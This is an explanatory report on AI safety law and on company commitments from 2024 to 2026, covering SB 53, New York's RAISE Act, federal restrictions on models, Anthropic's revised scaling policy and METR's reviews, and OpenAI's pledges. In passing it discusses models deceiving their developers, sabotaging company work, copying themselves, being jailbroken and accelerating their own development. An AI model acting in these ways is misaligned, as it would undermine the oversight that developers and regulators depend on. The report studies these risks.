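In 2024, before R1's release, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered only the largest models and could give people a false sense of security. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

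SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, but it also counts operations used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with "catastrophic" risks, those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The table compares the law with promises companies had made at the White House, in Seoul or in their own frameworks.

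| Voluntary promise | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Compulsory for large developers, who must also follow it |
| Explain changes to the framework | Compulsory within 30 days of a significant change |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Compulsory by the time of release |
| Share information with government | Compulsory for incidents and for summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
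| Protect unreleased weights | The framework must describe the protection; no minimum standard |
| Use outside testers | The company must disclose their role but need not use any |
| Watermarks and bug bounties | Not covered |
| Withhold a model that is too dangerous | Not required, unless the company's own framework promises it |

Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it injures or kills someone, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if the deception clearly increases the risk of catastrophe. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, which injured nobody, might not qualify.

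Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU's maximum fine is at least 15 times as high. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which may matter more than the fines because outsiders rarely know what happens inside a lab.

The last row of the table matters most. SB 53 doesn't generally require companies to stop work on dangerous models, but if a company's framework says it will stop and it doesn't, the attorney general can sue. The company can avoid this by changing the framework and publishing its reasons, so the law gives companies an incentive to promise less.

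Some companies have separated their legal duties from their wider promises. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, alongside its existing safety policy. OpenAI published a similar document in May 2026, which applies "relevant parts" of its main safety framework to legal obligations. The company says the main framework also includes practices that go beyond the law. Breaches of those practices may be harder to punish.

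### An alleged breach, and New York's law

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, before OpenAI made that separation. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded companies on the Seoul deadline, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The watchdog argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own against the company's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

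OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Vague wording makes a framework difficult to enforce, even when the law backs it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed.

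New York's RAISE Act was similarly softened. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates a state office to oversee the companies.

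California and New York both considered requiring developers to withhold dangerous models, but California dropped the requirement before R1 was released and New York dropped it afterward. The industry strongly opposed it both times, so R1 was probably not the deciding factor. R1 also did not stop either state from passing a law.

### Washington restricts models in 2026

Federal policy changed direction in the spring of 2026, when the newest models became good enough at hacking to worry officials. Trump was due to sign an order on the subject on 21 May but called off the signing, saying he did not want to hinder America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The decision reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive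 Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced hacking abilities. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public release could come later than that, although summaries such as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describe the period as 30 days before deployment.

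The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift from AI safety, including how models behave, to security against attacks. Biden's order had required companies to provide information about biological weapons and self-copying as well as hacking.

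Yet that same month the administration used other means to stop models from reaching the public. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Anthropic suspended both models as a result. Officials then judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar abilities, and the company had to divide access into restricted tiers, Nolan reported. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) called the month's measures an "unprecedented expansion" of federal oversight.

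These restrictions went further than Biden's order, which could not keep a model off the market. But companies had no published threshold for when a restriction would apply. Officials finished the voluntary testing scheme on 3 August without disclosing the document, the measurements or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The scheme was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). An unpublished rule can prevent a dangerous release, but companies cannot plan for it and the public cannot tell whether officials apply it evenly to competing companies.

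### Guardrails, the task force and Congress

Trump and the heads of AI companies signed a public, voluntary accord on 29 September. It includes outside audits and board committees, and states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. ABC News noted that by early November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

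On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The remarks are compatible if the guardrails are voluntary or officials impose them case by case, which is roughly how his administration had acted since June.

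Congress could replace this improvised system, but much of its debate has been about whether to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Supporters of the ban had argued that inconsistent state rules would help China. That December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and the department later joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

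A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would create federal rules for AI and temporarily override some state laws. The Congressional Research Service lists another bill that would require developers to evaluate certain models before deployment. In October, Politico published a draft that Anthropic had been circulating. It would let the government block a model by proving in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak, and Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so no federal statute required developers to test a frontier model before releasing it.

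## Anthropic's promise to pause

Without a federal law on testing, much still depends on American companies' voluntary promises. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made one of the most demanding in September 2023, when it promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, 13 months after DeepSeek released R1 and before any model had triggered a pause. It kept the safeguards it had already built and began publishing more about its models' risks. In November 2026 it announced that it had reached its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Under the new policy, reaching the threshold led to more security work and outside review but did not require a pause.

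### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, describes a set of model capabilities and the precautions they require.

- *ASL-1* covers models that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program.
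- *ASL-2* covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be much use. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level. The precautions largely repeated the White House commitments.
- *ASL-3* covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help.
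- *ASL-4* had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write one before it trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models but could not yet follow the safety procedures for their level. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computing power, so the company could not avoid the promise by training more efficiently.

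Anthropic had to have security against theft ready before it trained an ASL-3 model, because the model's weights would be dangerous as soon as they existed. Protection against misuse could wait until people, including Anthropic's own staff, started using the model.

Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold. This measure counts better training methods as extra computation. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which Anthropic expected real danger. If a model narrowly avoided the warning in one test, its effective compute could reach at most four times the warning level by the next test, still below the expected danger level of about six times.

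If a test gave a warning and the next level's security was ready, Anthropic would put it in place and continue training. If the security was not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test was too sensitive. If the danger was real, training could not resume until the company had defined the next level and put its security in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

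In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic advertised the pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy.

### The exception for rivals

Version 1 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI could help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

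Anthropic did not count ordinary competition as an emergency. It said in a footnote that equally dangerous models from other companies would not justify relaxing its standards, because the risk from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

A year later Anthropic accepted much of the reasoning it had rejected. The second version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the broader exception to this version. The exception applied if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own model would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the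 overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

A careless competitor was enough to trigger the new exception, which no longer required a clearly malicious actor or an imminent catastrophe. This wording was in a footnote, while the opening summary still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Many people read the summary and thought the promise was firmer than it was.

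Anthropic loosened other parts of version 1 at the same time. Early signs of self-copying would now lead to more tests and faster preparation instead of triggering ASL-3. The company also dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science of testing was too immature to measure it. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

According to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not followed version 1 perfectly. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests did not use standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. These were small lapses, and we know about them only because Anthropic disclosed them.

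### The safeguards it switched on in May 2025

The policy was first really tested in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer treat its newest model as ASL-2 and activated the ASL-3 safeguards. The most important of these are classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also tightened control over who can access the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it had been improving the safeguards since then, and promised in version 3.0 of the policy to keep protections at least as strong. By the definitions used here, this commitment held.

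However, Anthropic had made the promise easier to keep shortly beforehand. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records two changes that spring. On 31 March the company withdrew its promise to define tests for each level before reaching the one below, so it no longer had to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with standing access to the weights. Anthropic still rated all its models ASL-2 on that date, so it made this change at most 17 days before the standard came into use.

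Anthropic's stated reason was that someone trying to make a biological weapon would be more likely to use a jailbreak than to steal a model, and that few employees could steal one anyway. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic had reconsidered the threat or had found that it could not meet the older standard in time.

Anthropic later said it had introduced ASL-3 "at reasonable costs". So the policy did change the company's behaviour, but the pause was meant for a harder case, in which the safeguards were too expensive or did not exist.

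### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stricter measures moved into the second group. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
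|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stop scaling or delay release if safeguards fall behind | Stop training comparable or stronger models until ASL-3 security is ready | No general promise; delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Careless rivals | Loosen only in an "extreme emergency" | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
| Future security standards | Define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models | Protection against theft by states at the higher AI research threshold | Keep ASL-3; protection against states is a recommendation for the industry |
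| AI research threshold | A rough guess, as part of ASL-4 | Automating an entry-level researcher, then dramatically faster progress | Two years of progress in one |
| Reporting | Test results after release, where possible | Summaries of reports on abilities and safeguards with each release | A Risk Report every three to six months, including some internal models |
| Outside review | Expert red-teaming of ASL-3 models | Yearly check on whether Anthropic followed its procedures | The yearly check, plus review of Risk Reports in some cases |

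In version 2.2, the higher AI research threshold was two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate compressed into one, which Anthropic put at roughly 1,000-fold. It estimated that in those years, computing power for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year, more efficient algorithms added an annual factor of 2.8, and improvements after training added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or 35² over two years. In version 3.0, Anthropic kept the threshold of two years' progress in one but dropped the 1,000-fold figure.

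Anthropic calls a model that reaches this threshold "highly capable". The company's new terms on competitors apply mainly to such models and cover three situations.

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all the competitors at this level can make such an argument for their own models, Anthropic will delay until it can too. If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

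None of these terms requires a delay when several companies are closely matched and at least one is careless. This is what people usually mean by an AI race, and companies face the most pressure to cut corners in this situation. Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause had covered it.

Williams and Freund note that Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks and removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under assessment without setting a threshold. Anthropic did not explain the omission. Four months later, officials in Washington were worried enough about new models' hacking abilities to restrict the models, including two of Anthropic's.

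### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. One was that thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

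This ambiguity is a real problem, but it does not explain why Anthropic dropped the pause. Version 2 already required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless the company could show otherwise, and Anthropic followed that rule with ASL-3. The ambiguity mainly made it harder to persuade others, such as governments, of a danger that Anthropic itself was unsure about.

Another reason was politics. Anthropic had expected governments to help once models reached the higher thresholds. Instead, it wrote that policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth" and that safety had made little progress in Washington.

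The last reason was that no company could meet some of the future requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which has ranked levels of security for model weights. The top level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state hackers in their highest-priority operations. RAND describes it as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

The impossibility of SL5 doesn't show that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could not reach SL4, which is one level lower. According to Williams and Freund, the old ASL-4 security standard corresponded to SL4, and version 3.0 recommends SL4 to the industry at the AI research threshold. SL5 is still relevant, because Anthropic said in 2025 that this threshold might need even stronger protection.

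Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for that, because a standard too loose to constrain it would have been much harder for outsiders to spot than one it had openly abandoned.

### Whether stopping alone makes the world less safe

These reasons rest on the argument that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, Anthropic argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

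Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has defended the change at length. Williams and Freund report that he stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, argues that the highest standards of security are out of reach for now, and thinks that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could mean enormous costs or a pause.

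The case against pausing is strongest when a company is level with its rivals, because withholding a dangerous model protects few people if rivals have similar ones. The case is much weaker when the company is ahead, because its next model would create a new danger and show competitors what is possible. Anthropic accepts this, since its new terms require a delay when it has a clear lead. But Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is clear, and it has a commercial interest in deciding that it isn't.

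How much a pause hurts a company also depends on its length. A company will fall out of the race if it stops for years, but probably not if it stops for a month. Anthropic's 2023 promise had no time limit, so keeping it could have hurt the company badly. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause for a fixed period and then publicly decide whether to continue.

More importantly, the argument treats the behaviour of rivals and governments as fixed, but one purpose of the 2023 policy was to change it. Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the risk seriously, and could have prompted others to act. Admitting an unacceptable risk in a report that justifies a release would not have the same effect.

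OpenAI and Google published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, so Anthropic had influenced rivals before, though publishing a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing. The US government intervened quickly in the summer of 2026, when models became good at hacking, which suggests that officials respond to vivid evidence of danger. A leading company that halted its own training might have provided such evidence, or it might have been ignored, as the pause letter was.

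The argument seems good enough to justify an exception, but Anthropic's promise already included one. Williams and Freund defend the decision to drop the promise altogether. They think Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option because using the exception would have tempted the company to claim that its model added little to the risk even when it added a lot.

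That temptation remains under version 3.0, because Anthropic can still justify a release by comparing its model with rivals' models. It now has to admit when the absolute risk is high and publish the comparison. If the comparison played a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report. Anthropic could have added these useful checks to the old exception and kept the general rule.

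### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics complained that Anthropic had made its commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. They understand why some people now trust the company less, though they largely accept its reasons for the change. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher and blamed Anthropic for weakening safety frameworks across the industry.

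Anthropic did not break the promise in the narrow sense. Version 1 of the policy let the company change it if the board approved and the public could see the new text before it took effect. No public evidence shows that Anthropic trained a model when its rules required it to stop. But people do not usually consider a promise kept if its maker withdraws it before it becomes hard to keep. By the definitions used here, Anthropic openly revised its policy, and the promise to pause lapsed.

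Williams and Freund's overall verdict was mixed. Their first reaction was "rather negative", partly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections and had promised to publish more, and they had also doubted that it would ever pause.

They also argue that if the underlying problem is that companies cannot act alone, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. They say it could have promised a minimum number of safety staff, or required the board to approve the release of any very capable model, without falling far behind its rivals.

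They also feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. Less than two months later, Meta retreated from its own promise to pause, a move the institute's reviewers criticised. Meta may have already planned this, so it was not necessarily following Anthropic.

### What part R1 played

R1 came out 13 months before Anthropic dropped the pause, so it could have influenced the decision, but so could many other things in that time. In its announcement, Anthropic blamed competition and the political climate in general and did not mention DeepSeek. Three months before R1 came out, Anthropic had also already adopted the exception that let it lower its safeguards when rivals were careless, so that idea cannot have come from R1.

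Competition with OpenAI, Google and xAI was probably enough to make an unlimited pause unattractive. The change of administration also mattered, since Anthropic had counted on government help at the higher thresholds. R1 may have strengthened Washington's emphasis on beating China, but Trump had already revoked Biden's AI order and set his own policy.

Another likely cause is that the promise was about to become harder to keep. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had made the risk of a model pursuing its own goals acceptably low. The next threshold required security against theft by states.

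In the same week as the rewrite, Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon came to a head, and the administration blacklisted the company. The two events appear to be unrelated. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, so dropping the pause, which restricted the models Anthropic could build, would not have satisfied the Pentagon. Anthropic also published its first Risk Report and a plan for safety work alongside version 3.0, and these must have taken longer than a week to prepare. If anything, the dispute shows that Anthropic would still accept a heavy penalty to keep some of its limits.

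### Later versions and the first Risk Reports

Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May 2026. In version 3.1, from 2 April, it said it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and would "strongly consider" doing so even where the terms on competitors did not require it. This added no obligation, since a company is always free to pause, but it reassured some readers. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

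Anthropic's plan for safety work, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, contains public goals that the company describes as nonbinding. By April it had met two of them, by launching ambitious research projects on security and writing an internal report on how long it should keep users' data. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, and Anthropic then replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

Anthropic offered Risk Reports as the main replacement for the pause. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a Risk Report covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It published reports in February and August 2026, which fits its promise of one every three to six months.

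The nonprofit METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before version 3.0, starting with a pilot report in 2025. In March 2026, it published its review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

In May, METR (2026) was more critical, finding that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and said earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to fully automate it.

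### METR's findings in November 2026

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. Over 11 weeks from mid-August, a small METR team examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main finding, reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

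METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The main number is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Tasks with clear right answers are also easier to improve on than researchers' messier work.

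METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong. METR reported that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it soon might.

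The public cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, because publishing the details could do harm if they sped up careless rivals. But competition then also limits the transparency that was supposed to make up for the loss of the promise to pause.

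METR published a second document the same day, on the August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which described the speedup from AI differently. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested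 that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement may have been literally true, but it hid how close the company was to a threshold with consequences. The policy requires an outside review only after Anthropic decides that a model is highly capable. METR found the discrepancy because Anthropic had let it look before a review was required.

### What meeting the threshold triggered

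On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said this in an amended S-1, a filing for investors ahead of its stock-market listing. False statements in an S-1 can bring legal liability. The company said its decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

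Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, sets the threshold at double the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. The company need only "observe or expect" the doubling for the threshold to be met. If a model's effective compute would normally grow 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at double the rate. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the work does not always produce twice the progress.

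METR's central figures fit Anthropic's claim that it had not yet observed a doubling in this sense. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate, and the current rate would be about 1.7 times that. But the estimates are so uncertain that the true ratio could easily be above two.

Under version 3.1, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to five things:

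- complete significant research projects on protecting its systems against the best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models;
- assess Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined;
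- publish Risk Reports on this work, with review by at least one qualified and disinterested outsider.

Models that meet the threshold also count as highly capable, so the terms about competitors apply to them. Anthropic must delay if it has a clear lead and cannot show that the catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at this level are safer. Anthropic may continue if competitors are close behind and at least one of them is careless.

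Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to protect its model weights against theft by states. Under version 2.2, the company would have needed at least that protection before training or deploying a model that reached the higher AI research threshold. The old threshold used a different measure, so it might not have applied yet. Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for cases where rivals were careless, but it would have had to do so publicly.

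Dario Amodei did announce a slowdown three weeks later, with the 14-day wait before new models help to improve later ones and the six-week delay to Anthropic's next release. This was more than any other leading company had offered. Unlike the pause promised in 2023, which would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, the 14-day wait has a fixed length.

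## OpenAI's promises about rivals, testing and stopping

No model had triggered Anthropic's promise to pause when the company withdrew it. OpenAI made a similar promise in its safety framework, and in August 2026 one of its models came close enough to the threshold to test that promise.

OpenAI had also promised to help a careful rival that was close to building AGI first, to give a fifth of its computing power to alignment research, and to test its models for severe risks. The promise to help a rival is still formally in place. The computing pledge lapsed in May 2024, eight months before R1, and OpenAI revised its testing rules in April 2025. It stopped some training in 2026, mainly because its models had broken into another company's systems.

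### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it published its Charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April 2018. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of building AGI could become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

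The idea is that a leading developer can slow down without losing its lead if its closest rival stops competing and helps it. This works best with two developers. By 2026 there were several, so a leader with OpenAI's help would still have had to worry about the others.

OpenAI also decides whether a rival qualifies. It would have to conclude that the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and has a better than even chance of building AGI within two years. DeepSeek did not come close to meeting those conditions with R1, so Sam Altman did not breach the Charter when he responded by promising to bring some releases forward. Anthropic in late 2026 is a harder case, because it was arguably both ahead of OpenAI and safety-conscious. But OpenAI could still say that Anthropic was more than two years from AGI, or that OpenAI was just as close. OpenAI has never publicly applied the clause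 to any rival.

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as part of a structure meant to give the company good incentives. Another part was a cap on investors' returns, which OpenAI dropped when it restructured in 2025.

The clause was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but the company had left it out of a new set of principles published in April. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside, which goes a little too far because OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter and still linked to it in November. But Altman no longer seems to believe in the idea behind the clause. That same month he compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that the solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. Handing OpenAI's resources to a single leading project would concentrate the technology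 instead.

The promise has not lapsed, but it has never required OpenAI to do anything, so it would be generous to say that it held.

### A fifth of the computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, which had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the work.

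The pledge covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured "to date". This fixed the amount in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If the company's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be 2% of the total by the end. OpenAI did not explain how it would count the 20%, and it never published how much the team used.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its research groups. That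 arrangement could still have met the pledge, but OpenAI never showed that it had kept it.

By the definitions used here, the pledge lapsed. R1 cannot be the cause, because it came out eight months later. ChatGPT is a more plausible cause, because serving its users and training its successors required the same chips as the safety research. But OpenAI made the pledge seven months after releasing ChatGPT, when it already knew how popular the product was. It either underestimated how many chips the pledge would require or gave the pledge a low priority when it was time to provide them.

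### The Preparedness Framework, 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, was the company's first safety framework. Under it, OpenAI would score each model from low to critical in four risk categories, once without safeguards and once with them. The scores with safeguards would determine whether OpenAI could release the model or develop it further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version on 15 April 2025, 12 weeks after R1 came out.

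| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Hacking; biological and chemical weapons; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, critical |
| Release | Only if the risk with safeguards is medium or lower | At high, only once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
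| Further development | Only if the risk with safeguards is high or lower | At critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Critical level for hacking | Can exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", or plan and carry out novel attacks | Can exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out novel attacks |
| Critical level for AI research | Fully autonomous research, such as finding a way to double efficiency | A superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
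| Tests on fine-tuned models | Required | Suggested where OpenAI will release the weights |
| Careless rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards on four conditions |

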